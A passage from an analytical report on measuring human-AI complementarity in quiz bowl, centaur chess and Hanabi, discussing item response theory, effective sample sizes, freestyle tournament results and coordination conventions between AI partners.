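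| 28 / 26 / 18 / 28 | 50.3% | 51.7% | 75.8% | 24.1 | +19.2 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 30.0% | 80.0% | 86.0% | 6.0 | −0.2 |

The team chooses equally well in every row, but its complementarity ranges from 19 points to slightly below zero. In the 2025 mix, the 11% of questions that are harder for AI account for more than a third of the available gain.

The real labels are rough, because on average only 3.4 teams answered each part of a bonus. Suppose three teams and six AIs answer a part, each with a 60% chance of being right. The two sides' accuracy will differ by more than 20 percentage points nearly half the time, by luck alone. If Gor and colleagues labelled single parts, some of the questions labelled "harder for AI" may be balanced, and the AIs were unlucky on them. An organiser who wants a particular mix of questions should sort them using answers from a pilot and leave those answers out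 of the results.

### Writing questions that stump a computer

Adversarial question writers look for questions that people can answer but a computer gets wrong. *Trick Me If You Can* (2018) proposed giving this job to people because software was bad at it. A program for rewording sentences produced valid versions of quiz bowl questions only 3% of the time. The human writers saw the computer's guesses, with some indication of what had led to them, and edited their questions until the computer answered wrongly.

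Sung and colleagues used a similar method for *GRACE*. One question, with the answer "three", originally had a clue about the number of characters in the name of a Chinese classic. The model got it right, so an editor revised the question until the model failed but people could still answer it. A guide for writers, *how to stump a computer*, suggests paraphrase, multi-step reasoning, mathematics and material in more than one language. It also warns that people who try to trick a computer sometimes just write bad questions.

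The method worked on a 2025 music question whose clues described rhythms and themes from works by Clara Schumann. According to QANTA, human players often waited while AIs confidently answered Liszt or Chopin. For 2026, QANTA asked writers for clues that need visual interpretation or cultural knowledge, and barred them from communicating with the teams building AIs.

These questions are useful for studying how people handle an AI's mistakes because they produce many of them. But they are a poor guide to how often an AI will mislead people at work, where its failures may be less predictable, as Gor and colleagues acknowledge.

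### Ability and difficulty

A team's percentage of right answers also depends on which questions it faced. Maryland teams played only the bonuses they had won, so two teams that both scored 60% may have answered sets of different difficulty. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating an ability s for each player and a difficulty d for each question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

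| Ability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

On a graph this is the S-shaped logistic curve. An extra unit of ability helps most when the player has about an even chance of answering correctly, and hardly at all when the question is very easy or very hard for them. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the answers. The players don't all have to answer the same questions, as long as their question sets overlap enough to connect them.

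A common extension multiplies s − d by the question's discrimination, which measures how well the question separates strong players from weak ones. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "What is a capital of Georgia?", to which the answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. Knowing more geography does not help a player guess which one the writer meant, so the discrimination is close to zero. An organiser can use estimates of discrimination to find bad questions.

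Sung, Gor and colleagues also used the model to track how adversarial questions age. They compared above-average people with above-average AI models from 2020 to 2024. The questions from *Trick Me If You Can* strongly favoured people in 2020, but people lost much of that advantage over the next four years. Two other sets have favoured the AI models since 2022. Anyone who reuses an old set of questions should therefore measure the AI baseline again.

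### What CAIMIRA found in 2024

With a single ability score, the better player has the better chance on every question (unless the discrimination is zero). A team could never gain by trusting the people on one topic and the AI on another. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, got round this with CAIMIRA, a model that gives each player several skills and each question a difficulty for each skill. It also gives the question weights, adding up to 1, for how much each skill matters:

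P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x is the weighted sum of (skill − difficulty)

Suppose a person has a skill of 2 in lateral thinking and 0 in history, an AI has the reverse, and all difficulties are 0. On a question weighted 90% towards lateral thinking, x is 1.8 for the person and 0.2 for the AI, so their chances of answering correctly are 86% and 55%. On a question weighted 90% towards history, these chances are reversed. CAIMIRA estimates the weights and difficulties from the question's text, so a designer could use it to predict the mix of questions in a new packet before anyone plays it.

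Gor, Daumé and colleagues fitted the model to more than 300,000 responses from 155 people and about 70 AI systems, and found that five skills were enough. People did best on what the researchers called abductive recall, which means working out who or what an indirect description refers to. Roger Craig, one of the *Jeopardy!* champions who beat the Maryland computer in 2019, told Carroll that similar questions were "squishy" and sometimes tripped up the system. Large models such as GPT-4-Turbo did better than people on history and events, where the clues point more directly to names and places.

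Some of the human advantage may have come from combining people's answers. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so Gor, Daumé and colleagues grouped many of the players into artificial players of 5, 10 or 15 people, which answered by majority vote. They conclude that GPT-4-Turbo matched individual people on difficult abductive questions. The AIs may also have had an advantage, because the questions had been public since 2011 and could have been in the training data.

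These results are now mainly of historical interest. By 2025 the Maryland AIs were well ahead of experienced players, even on questions aimed partly at AI weaknesses, and the best systems on the 2026 leaderboard got almost 90% of bonus parts right. Small models have improved as well. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) tested models of 4.7 to 19 GB on 529,939 *Jeopardy!* clues, and reports that by 2023 chatbots had matched or beaten IBM's Watson on the questions from its 2011 match.

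*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that 30 models with downloadable weights did well on science and encyclopedic questions but struggled with popular culture and recent events. On their weak topics, the models did badly even on easy questions, whereas people's scores fell gradually as the questions got harder. None of these models had more than 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may not share this weakness.

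### Measuring ability with and without AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used item response theory to estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with an AI:

alone: ability alone − difficulty

with AI: ability with AI − (difficulty + change in difficulty when an AI helps)

Each difference goes into the logistic curve as before. The last term matters because an AI makes some questions much easier but barely helps with others. Without this term, someone who happened to get questions that suited the AI would look like a good collaborator.

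The data came from 667 people and 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine with a chatbot, earning 10 cents per right answer. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, assigned at random.

People alone got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. Working with Llama raised people's accuracy by 16 percentage points, and working with GPT-4o raised it by 24. These gains are uplift, because the comparison is with people alone, though Riedl and Weidmann call them synergy. The gain with Llama is also complementarity, since people alone did better than Llama alone. With GPT-4o, people reached about 80%, which is 8 or 9 points above GPT-4o's 71% alone, so complementarity was 8 or 9 points.

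People's odds of answering correctly roughly doubled on questions that the AI usually got wrong and quadrupled on the others. Riedl and Weidmann argue that the improvement on the first group shows that people did more than copy the AI. However, they counted an AI as unable to solve a question if its accuracy was 50% or less, and an AI that is right 40% of the time still gives people many correct answers to copy.

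The correlation between ability alone and ability with AI was 0.34, or 0.64 among people who answered six questions alone, for whom the estimate is more precise. People who did well alone tended to do well with AI, but there were many exceptions. This is better evidence on whether the two skills are related than the nine Maryland teams provide, although Riedl and Weidmann measured accuracy with AI rather than errors of reliance. They make no claims about individuals, because three to six solo questions are too few to rank anybody.

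They also had a language model rate people's prompts for signs that the writer was thinking about what the AI knew. People with higher ratings did better with AI but not clearly better alone. A person who writes good prompts for some other reason might get the same rating, so the cause is uncertain.

### Advice without a conversation

Like the Maryland players, the participants in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the study by Bansal and colleagues, saw an AI's answer, confidence and explanation but could not question it. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed that study's data, which covered 1,621 people and 65,840 answers. Some people judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive, and others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test:

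| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People with AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Change from people alone, AI right | +6.3 | +11.3 | +24.7 |
| Change from people alone, AI wrong | −10.9 | −13.2 | −14.2 |
| Share of available gain | 38% | 36% | 21% |

People who saw the AI's advice did better than people working alone only on questions the AI got right. They did worse on all 23 questions it got wrong.

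The LSAT result depends heavily on which questions were in the test. The AI was right on 13 of the 20 questions (65%), and people working with it beat that score by 4.3 points. The figures imply that these people scored about 83% when the AI was right and 44% when it was wrong. If Bansal and colleagues had swapped two of the questions the AI got wrong for two it got right, and people had behaved in the same way, the AI would have scored 75% and people with AI only about 73%, so there would have been no complementarity.

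Riedl and Weidmann therefore treated the questions as a sample and estimated by how much the team would beat its better member on other questions of the same kind, with the AI's accuracy unchanged. The estimated lead was 3.6 points for book reviews (95% interval 1.0 to 6.6) and 4.8 for beer reviews (1.0 to 7.2). For the LSAT it was 4.2 points, but the interval ran from −2.1 to 9.9, so the advantage might not appear on a new test.

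People also varied considerably in how readily they followed the AI. Someone who nearly always follows it will score well when it is right 84% of the time and badly when it is right half the time. Changing the questions can therefore change a tournament's ranking, even if no player gets better or worse.

### How much nine teams can show

Gor and colleagues report 1,440 bonus answers, but these came from only nine teams, so they contain less information than 1,440 answers from separate teams. A standard formula gives the effective sample size:

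effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of answers, m the number per team, and ρ the correlation between results from the same team. With 1,440 answers and nine teams, m is 160.

Take the 4.1-point lead of the final answers over the better AI on each question. The error counts suggest that the final answer was right and both AIs wrong about 7% of the time, and that the team missed a right AI answer about 3% of the time. This gives the following margins of error for different values of ρ, which nobody has published:

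| ρ | Effective number of answers | 95% margin on the 4.1-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,440 | ±1.6 |
| 0.02 | 344 | ±4.0 |
| 0.05 | 161 | ±5.8 |
| 0.10 | 85 | ±8.0 |

A correlation (ρ) of 0.05 is enough to make the lead uncertain for teams in general, although it did occur among these nine teams. The uplift of 38.9 points is much safer. Gor and colleagues tested it with a method that treats every answer as independent and got a test statistic of 672, where about 4 would be significant. A ρ of 0.10 would require dividing that statistic by 17, which still leaves about 40.

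Adding more questions would barely help. If ρ is 0.05, having each of the nine teams answer 320 questions instead of 160 raises the effective sample size only from 161 to 170. Doubling the number of teams while keeping 160 questions each doubles it to 322. An organiser who can afford either more questions or more teams should usually add teams.

The questions form clusters too. The 420 bonus parts came from 140 bonuses, and the three parts of a bonus share a theme. At 20 bonuses per game, the bonuses fill only seven packets, each with its own broader theme. Seven is a small sample if complementarity depends on the theme. The organisers also picked the themes because they expected people or AIs to struggle with them. The players within a team are also a sample, and replacing one of the three people could change how the whole team treats its AIs.

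A suitable analysis lets results vary by team, by question, and by player where individual answers exist, as Riedl and Weidmann's did for people and questions. A simpler check is to leave out one team at a time, then one packet at a time, and see whether the lead remains. Organisers should also publish complementarity for each type of question. A reader who expects only 2% of their own questions to be harder for AI, rather than the tournament's 11%, could then reweight the results.

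## Chess: adding a person to a stronger engine

Chess games normally start from one position, and from there the engine is the stronger player. The organiser therefore can't balance the contest as a quiz organiser can, by picking questions that people know and the AI does not. A person can still help if the engine sometimes chooses badly and the person can tell when it does.

Kasparov launched Advanced Chess at León, Spain, in 1998. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he describes his aim as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine"; he was not testing whether a person could improve a stronger engine. Both players had a computer. According to *Centaurs of vibe coding*, Kasparov drew the match 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier in ordinary chess. He explained that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The computers may well have narrowed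 the gap between the two players, though six games is a small sample. No computer played alone, so the match gives no evidence on whether either pair was better than its machine.

### The freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008

The PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments, a series of eight online events, allowed engines to play alone. Anyone could enter with any help they liked, including several computers, a grandmaster or a group of friends.

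The first event, in 2005, is famous because two American amateurs won it. Their team, ZackS, used three ordinary computers and four engines. The players were rated 1685 and 1398, far below master level. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they won the final 2.5–1.5 against a grandmaster and a strong colleague. Their opponents also had computers, so the final compared two human-computer teams.

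The earlier rounds are better evidence about engines. The favourite was Hydra, a program running on special chess hardware, which entered twice. It scored 3.5 out of 8 with 16 processors and no human help, and 4 with 32 processors and some human help, while ZackS scored 6.5. But the larger machine was running a version that had been installed two days before the event and not fully tested, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. Only one was a machine on its own, and it lost to a grandmaster with a weaker computer.

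Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who also competed, reported on many of the later events. These are the results that bear most directly on engines playing alone:

| Event | Winner | Engines playing alone |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2005 | ZackS | One reached the quarter-finals |
| Second, 2006 | Zor_Champ, a team using Hydra | Rybka came third |
| Third, 2006 | Team of Vasik Rajlich, Rybka's programmer | One tied for first in the main tournament |
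| Fifth, 2007 | Dagh Nielsen, with Rybka | Two qualified, but switched to centaur play for the final |
| Sixth, 2007 | Vasik and Iweta Rajlich, with Rybka | One won the main tournament and came sixth in the final |

The second event came closest to a controlled comparison. *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2006) reports that Rajlich, an International Master, finished second with help from the engine Rybka, and that Rybka finished third without him. They were only one place apart in one short event, and Nickel does not give the two entrants' hardware.

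It is less clear whether to count the winner as an engine alone or as a mixed team. Hydra had played unaided under the name Zor_Champ in 2005, but in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007), Nickel wondered whether an engine-only player would become champion "for the first time", which implies that people had helped Hydra win the title the year before.

He meant Mission Control, a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors. It had just won the main tournament of the sixth event, in which about half of the 112 entrants let their engines play automatically. Five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engine-only. The finalists then had about three weeks to prepare, and Mission Control scored only 4 out of 9 in the final.

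The engine lost its first game after a centaur team called Flyingfatman steered it into a sharp opening and played a fairly new move that was not in its opening book, the store of moves an engine plays without calculating. The engine kept playing quickly, and the game was lost by the time it found the sacrifice that would beat it. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, presents this as a centaur exploiting the limited depth to which an engine can search.

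The same final shows why an organiser should record who chose the moves in each game. Flyingfatman had played the first six rounds of the main tournament as an engine alone. Klosterfrau tied for second in the final after using a human player in only two of its nine games. Counting either team as a centaur in every game would credit people with results an engine achieved by itself.

The organisers also changed the time limit in people's favour. The second event gave each player 45 minutes plus five seconds a move. Afterwards, the organisers went back to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move so that people could "play a more constructive role" against the pure engines. A shorter time limit therefore handicaps teams that include a person, because the person needs time to question the engine's moves.

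Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) write in *Modeling the Centaur* that centaurs consistently took first place in these events. This seems right, but it shows only that the best centaurs, given time to prepare, finished ahead of the best unaided engines that entered, including some on much faster hardware. It does not show how much a person adds to a given engine, because a centaur could also run several engines, borrow computers and study a particular opponent.

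### Centaurs against engines in 2014

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 gives a better estimate, because Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counted the games between centaurs and engines separately. Thirty players met each other once, with 90 minutes each plus 15 seconds a move, and could choose before every round whether to play as a centaur or leave the game to an engine. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led engines 53.5 to 42.5. The totals can be split by colour, which matters because White moves first:

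| Centaur's colour | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 64.8% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44.0% |

The centaurs had White more often, which inflates their overall score of 55.7%. With equal colours it would be about 54.4%, a lead of roughly 30 rating points. The 95% margin is about six percentage points either way, so the lead could be due to chance.

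Hardware may account for some of the centaurs' lead. Thirty of the 96 games were against a private engine running on 16 or 20 processor cores, more than most of the field had, and the centaurs broke even in those games, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws. Their whole lead came from the other 66 games, in which they scored 58%. Some of their opponents in those games were centaur players who had other commitments that day and left an engine running, so they played below the level an engine player could reach.

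Nickel concluded that the centaurs gained their advantage mainly by exploiting the opening, which fits their success with White. An engine that plays automatically is also predictable. In *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, one of the two leaders in 2014 describes choosing an opening against such an opponent because it improved his chances of beating engines. The engine had nobody to prepare a surprise for him in return. An organiser who wants to measure what a person adds during the game should therefore give both sides the same opening book, or start them from positions that neither has seen.

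### Whether good chess players make good centaurs

If people contributed their own understanding of chess, strong players should have made strong centaurs. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, tested this by following 112 people across three kinds of tournament: ordinary chess, centaur chess and engine chess, in which people choose and set up an engine but do not touch it during the game. They measured chess skill by Elo rating and estimated how much a rating 183 points higher (one standard deviation) changed the result:

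| Format | Games analysed | Draw rate | Change in chance of winning | Change in chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,929 | 39% | +22 points | −16 points |
| Centaur | 905 | 54% | None detected | About −2 points |
| Engine | 122 | 77% | None detected | None detected |

Krakowski and colleagues call the one remaining effect negligible and put it at 0.01%. That appears to be the effect of a single rating point, so in the table it is multiplied by 183. The result, about two percentage points, is still small, but a strong player may be slightly better at helping a centaur avoid trouble.

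Krakowski and colleagues conclude that working with engines is a skill of its own. They rated each person on their results in earlier centaur games, and a rating one standard deviation higher raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points. This rating had no clear relationship to ordinary chess skill. They found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners, ten of whom had studied computer science, data science or software engineering.

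Consistently high centaur ratings might also reflect better equipment. Somebody with a faster computer will tend to win year after year, even without any special skill. Some analyses control for the engine's rating, but not for the hardware. A tournament organiser could separate the effects of skill and equipment by lending all players identical machines.

The analysis also compares centaurs only with each other. If every person made the engine play slightly worse, those who weakened it least would still win most often, and the analysis would still find a lasting difference in skill. Showing complementarity requires games in which the same engine plays alone.

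### A simulated centaur

Shoresh and Loewenstein made that comparison with programs in place of people. For the human they used Maia, which imitated strong amateurs rated about 1900. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained Maia on online games to predict the move a person of a given level would play, good or bad. Its partner was Leela, an engine that learned only by playing against itself. Neither program looked ahead, so in the first experiment they were about equally strong.

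The two played as a team against a third engine, Stockfish. In each position, both proposed a move. If they agreed, the team played it, and if they disagreed, a "manager" chose between the two. The manager could never suggest a move of its own. Each team played 1,000 games, taking both colours from 500 opening positions, and scored 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. The last column applies the share of available gain used earlier for quiz bowl, with the near-oracle as the upper limit:

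| Who chooses the move | Average score | Share of available gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 | |
| Leela alone | 0.35 | |
| Expert manager, looking one step ahead | 0.48 | 20% |
| Expert manager at its best | 0.50 | 25% |
| Trained manager | 0.54 | 36% |
| Near-oracle | 0.80 | 100% |

The expert manager was a newer version of Stockfish, which picked whichever of the two proposed moves it rated higher. Letting it search much deeper, down to 15 steps, added little. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, although Maia and Leela would be playing.

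Suppose one of two moves leads to a position that an expert would win 90% of the time, but only by finding five difficult moves in a row. The other leads to a simpler position that the expert would win 70% of the time. The expert picks the first move, but the second is better for a team that would win 40% of the time from the difficult position and 60% from the simpler one.

The trained manager had much less chess knowledge than the expert. Shoresh and Loewenstein took positions in which Maia and Leela disagreed, played the game out once from each proposed move, and trained the manager on the results. It was given only the position, not the two moves. In the terms used for quiz bowl, it was delegating, while the expert, which was given both moves before choosing, was adopting. Delegation worked better here, probably because the trained manager had learned how this particular team tended to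 finish its games. It was also trained against only one opponent, so it might do worse against another.

Both managers achieved complementarity if only Maia and Leela count as team members. But the expert at its deepest setting would have scored 0.94 by playing its own moves, so anybody who had it available would let it play. Counting it as a member turns a gain of 10 points into a loss of 44. An organiser has to decide before the tournament whether an adviser or captain counts as a member when calculating the baseline.

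The near-oracle's result needs even more care because no person could choose moves the way it did. It simulated the game to the end after each proposed move, using an exact model of the opponent's replies, and picked the move that led to the better result. It would also gain something from choosing between two engines that merely made different random mistakes, so its score of 0.80 does not prove that a human style of play has special value. Replacing Maia with an equally strong engine that does not imitate people would show how much of the available gain comes from Maia's human-like moves.

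### Why the gain disappeared as the engine improved

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia as it was and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela. They strengthened the opponent too, so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. Both managers still beat Leela alone with the first of these versions, though by less than before, but neither did with the two strongest. The near-oracle still beat Leela by a wide margin with those two.

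The likely reason is that a stronger engine leaves fewer moves for its partner to correct. Suppose a manager faces 100 disagreements. It recognises 80% of the cases in which the weaker player has the better move, and in 10% of the other cases it follows the weaker player by mistake:

| Cases in which the weaker player is right | Good switches | Bad switches | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 7 | +17 |
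| 10 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 9.5 | −5.5 |

The manager is equally skilful in every row. In the last row, it would need to make mistakes in fewer than about 4% of the other cases to break even. Every switch counts equally in the table, but a single move can decide a chess game, so a perfect chooser might still gain a lot from five good switches. The near-oracle chose the weaker player only rarely. For an organiser, a large possible gain is therefore weak evidence that a real team can obtain any of it.

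The gap is wider still for people. The players studied by Krakowski and colleagues had an average rating slightly above 1800, and their engines averaged 3155. The two scales are only roughly comparable, but a player rated that far below an engine would normally almost never beat it. But a person can do things that Maia could not, such as asking the engine to look longer at a suspicious move. Shoresh and Loewenstein did not test teams with real people.

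### Formats that keep the weaker partner involved

In centaur chess a person can simply play every move the engine recommends. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade et al., 2024) used two formats in which a strong engine's weaker partner must choose moves itself. In one, a random draw before each move decides whether the strong engine or its weaker partner plays it, and the two cannot consult each other. In the other, based on a popular variant called "hand and brain", the strong engine names a type of piece and its partner chooses a move with it.

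The best move for an engine playing alone may be a poor one in a shared game. If the engine starts a complicated attack and its partner has to play the next move, the attack may collapse. Hamade and colleagues built engines that accounted for the partner's likely mistakes. These did better in the shared games than a conventional engine of the same family, even though they were weaker at ordinary chess. The weaker partners were programs, so the experiments do not show how well people would do in their place.

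Unlike centaur chess, these formats can show which of two engines is the better partner for a weaker player, provided that player and the opponents stay the same. The score cannot show complementarity, because a team that has to let a weak player choose half its moves will almost certainly be worse than the strong engine alone. Comparing engines this way can help an organiser choose an AI for people who will still make some of the decisions themselves.

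### Whether people still add anything

One view is that people now only hinder the engine. *Gwern about centaurs* argues that the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade and would have been shorter if researchers had kept working seriously on computer chess. Tournament reports describe many human errors that support this view. Nickel (2007), in *Freestyle Chess*, reports that a mouse slip decided a game in the second-last round of the fifth freestyle final. In 2014 he listed misread engine output and lost time among the centaurs' weaknesses.

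The other view is that people now contribute by choosing and setting up engines instead of choosing moves. Nielsen, who won the fifth event, was a club player rated 2163. He ran Rybka on two computers, one searching deeply for a single best move and the other comparing several alternatives. He thought knowing which lines his engine tended to neglect was more useful than adding a second engine that he knew less well.

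In a 2014 game, Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check but passed it over because several engines rated the position as a draw. His opponent could see the danger because Komodo, the engine he was using, had analysed the check. When Nickel tested the position later, Stockfish needed three minutes to find the move, and Houdini took 80 minutes to rate it even slightly above other moves. Günes added nothing to his engines in that position, but a player who noticed that engines disagreed about it and let the right one run longer would have won.

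Programs can now do some of this choosing too. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* describes a system that combines up to ten versions of AlphaZero, a self-taught engine, each with a different style. It played better than AlphaZero alone, with no person deciding which version to follow. Shoresh and Loewenstein's trained manager did a similar job. People still have to build and configure such systems, but they do that before the game. If that is all they contribute, a tournament compares engineers and provides little evidence of how well a person can supervise an AI while it is working.

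There is too little direct evidence to settle whether adding a person improves a stronger engine. *Chess as a prediction model of the artificial intelligence* points out that the claim that centaurs beat engines is hard to refute because there is so little data. Matches often don't isolate the person's contribution. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, for example, a grandmaster and one engine played against a different engine, so the result also depends on the difference between the engines. Nobody appears to have published a test from 2025 or 2026 in which a person with a current engine plays the same engine alone on equal hardware. Ciancarini and Pareschi, who mapped 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026, list human-AI complementarity among the subjects that still need research.

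People and engines still play together in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, and games between leading players now usually end in draws. Both sides have an engine, so a win shows only that one human-engine team beat another. On the available evidence, it seems reasonable to expect a person to contribute close to nothing during play against a top engine, and to put the burden of proof on anyone who claims more.

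### Why a game full of draws hides a small contribution

In 2007, 67% of the games in the fifth freestyle final and 62% of those in the sixth were drawn. In the fifth, only five of the 28 games among the top eight teams had a winner. By 2014, 72.5% of games between centaurs were drawn.

A chess game can end only in a win, a draw or a loss, so a slightly better move usually doesn't change the result. If a person improves a position from level to slightly favourable and the opponent's engine still holds the draw, the team scores half a point, the same as it would have without the person. The score reflects only the rare improvement that turns a draw into a win or a loss into a draw.

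Suppose a person's help is good enough that the team wins three of every four games that are not drawn. An organiser would need about 29 such games for an 80% chance of detecting this. The total number of games depends on the draw rate:

| Draw rate | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 61% (centaurs against engines in 2014) | 74 |
| 90% | 290 |
| 98% | 1,450 |
| 100% | No number is enough |

At a draw rate of 98%, this team would win three times as often as it loses but score only 50.5%. Somebody who saw only that score might conclude that the person did nothing. If every game is drawn, a useful adviser, a useless one and a slightly harmful one all score 50%.

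An organiser can reduce the number of draws by starting from unbalanced positions, chosen so that the engine alone wins about half its games with the better side, and letting each team play both sides. Shorter time limits would also produce more decisive games, but they would leave people less time to contribute. Unbalanced starting positions remove the opening preparation that seems to have been the centaurs' main advantage, so the organiser should say whether preparation counts as part of the contribution being measured.

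Examining the decisions directly would be more informative. The organiser could record the move the engine would have played and mark each position where the person overruled it. A computer could then play the game out many times from both moves, as Shoresh and Loewenstein did to train their manager. If the person's moves led to better results on average, the person improved on the engine's choices, even if all the actual games were drawn. The engine should have much more time in these playouts than it had in the game, since otherwise it might repeat the mistake the person corrected. It may also play more accurately than the team would have, so the organiser should check the result against playouts at the team's own strength.

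## Hanabi: scoring partners who must read each other's moves

Hanabi players cannot see their own cards, and a partner can describe them only through hints. A player who has no idea what to do therefore cannot just play an AI partner's choice of move, as a centaur chess player can with an engine. The score depends on whether the players interpret hints the same way, as well as on how well each of them plays.

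### One hint, two readings

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a turn from a small version of Hanabi with three colours and cards numbered 1 to 3. Two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2, were partners. They had already played the yellow 1, and one failed play would end the game. GPT 5.2 held another yellow 1, now useless, which an earlier hint had identified as a 1. It also held a playable red 1, which no hint had pointed out.

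Gemini's hint told GPT 5.2 only that two of its cards were 1s. Gemini gave the hint so that GPT 5.2 would infer that only the information about the second card was new, and play that card. But because the hint came after the yellow 1 had been played, GPT 5.2 concluded that both cards were probably playable. It chose the older one, which was another yellow 1 and therefore useless.

Both readings were reasonable. GPT 5.2's reading fits "good touch", a convention many human players use, under which players only point out cards that the team will eventually play. Conventions are shared rules for reading more into a move than its literal content. A partner following good touch could have hinted "red", which would have picked out only the playable card. A person who expected good touch might well have made the same mistake as GPT 5.2.

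Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much better players do than the literal content of hints would allow. Each time somebody plays a card, the researchers work out what it could be, given the hints and the cards that player can see. If eight unseen cards fit and three of them are playable, the literal chance of failure is 5/8. Then:

convention gap = average literal chance of failure − actual failure rate

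In 425 online games between people, the gap was 26.2 percentage points. The cards people played failed 5.3% of the time, whereas the cards that looked safest based on literal information would have failed 15.6% of the time. In simulated games between rule-based AIs, the gap was −0.6 percentage points, and most of the cards they played were certain to succeed.

A large gap may reflect a convention the players share, but it also appears when a partner tends to point out playable cards. These people used a platform whose community publishes its conventions, so the gap may be smaller among casual players.

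### How AIs develop private conventions

In self-play training, an AI plays many games with copies of itself and learns to favour the moves that led to high scores. If a "red" hint happens to come before a few successful plays of the fifth card, the AI and its copy may both learn that "red" means "play your fifth card". This code works as well as any other, so training does not remove it, but a second training run might produce "blue" instead. An AI called SAD averaged 24.0 points out of 25 with a copy of itself, but only 3.0 with separately trained versions.

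Researchers have tried three main remedies:

- **Other-play** uses the fact that renaming the colours leaves the game unchanged. The AI trains with a copy that sees the colours shuffled, so a code that depends on one particular colour fails. As Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, point out, somebody has to identify such symmetries in advance. The method also leaves some codes in place. For example, some other-play AIs use any colour hint to tell their partner to discard the fifth card.
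- **Off-belief learning** starts with an AI that interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint carries almost nothing beyond its literal content. A second-level AI interprets them as the moves of a first-level player, and so on. Because every training run starts from the same random player, separate runs tend to reach compatible readings. Over five levels, Fukushima and colleagues found that the convention gap rose from 1.6 to 21.7 points.
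- **Training on human games** first teaches an AI to predict the moves people made. It then improves through self-play, with a penalty for straying from those predictions. Imitation alone is fragile. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained two imitators on about 100,000 two-player games, and they scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with their own copies. After the second stage, this fell to 0.1% or less.

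### What to compare a mixed pair with

Nobody can play Hanabi alone, so the usual baselines do not exist. The closest substitutes are a pair of people and a pair of AIs. If S(H,A) is the average score of a mixed pair, S(H,H) that of two people and S(A,A) that of two copies of the AI, then:

uplift = S(H,A) − S(H,H)

complementarity = S(H,A) − max(S(H,H), S(A,A))

A third quantity shows how well the two kinds of player fit together:

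fit = S(H,A) − [S(H,H) + S(A,A)] / 2

If people and AIs worked together smoothly, a mixed pair might score about halfway between an all-human pair and an all-AI pair, and fit would be near zero. A strongly negative fit suggests that the partners misread each other.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected published scores for several AIs. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people online. Together they produce these results:

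| AI | Two AIs | Person and AI | Uplift | Complementarity | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional (rule-based) | 12.6 | 15.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 9.2 | −7.8 | −14.8 | −11.3 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 15.8 | −1.2 | −8.3 | −4.8 |

The scores come from different groups of people and different test conditions, so the table allows only rough comparisons. Still, Intentional was a much better partner for people than SAD, despite being a much weaker player. It chooses each hint based on what the hint should lead the person to do.

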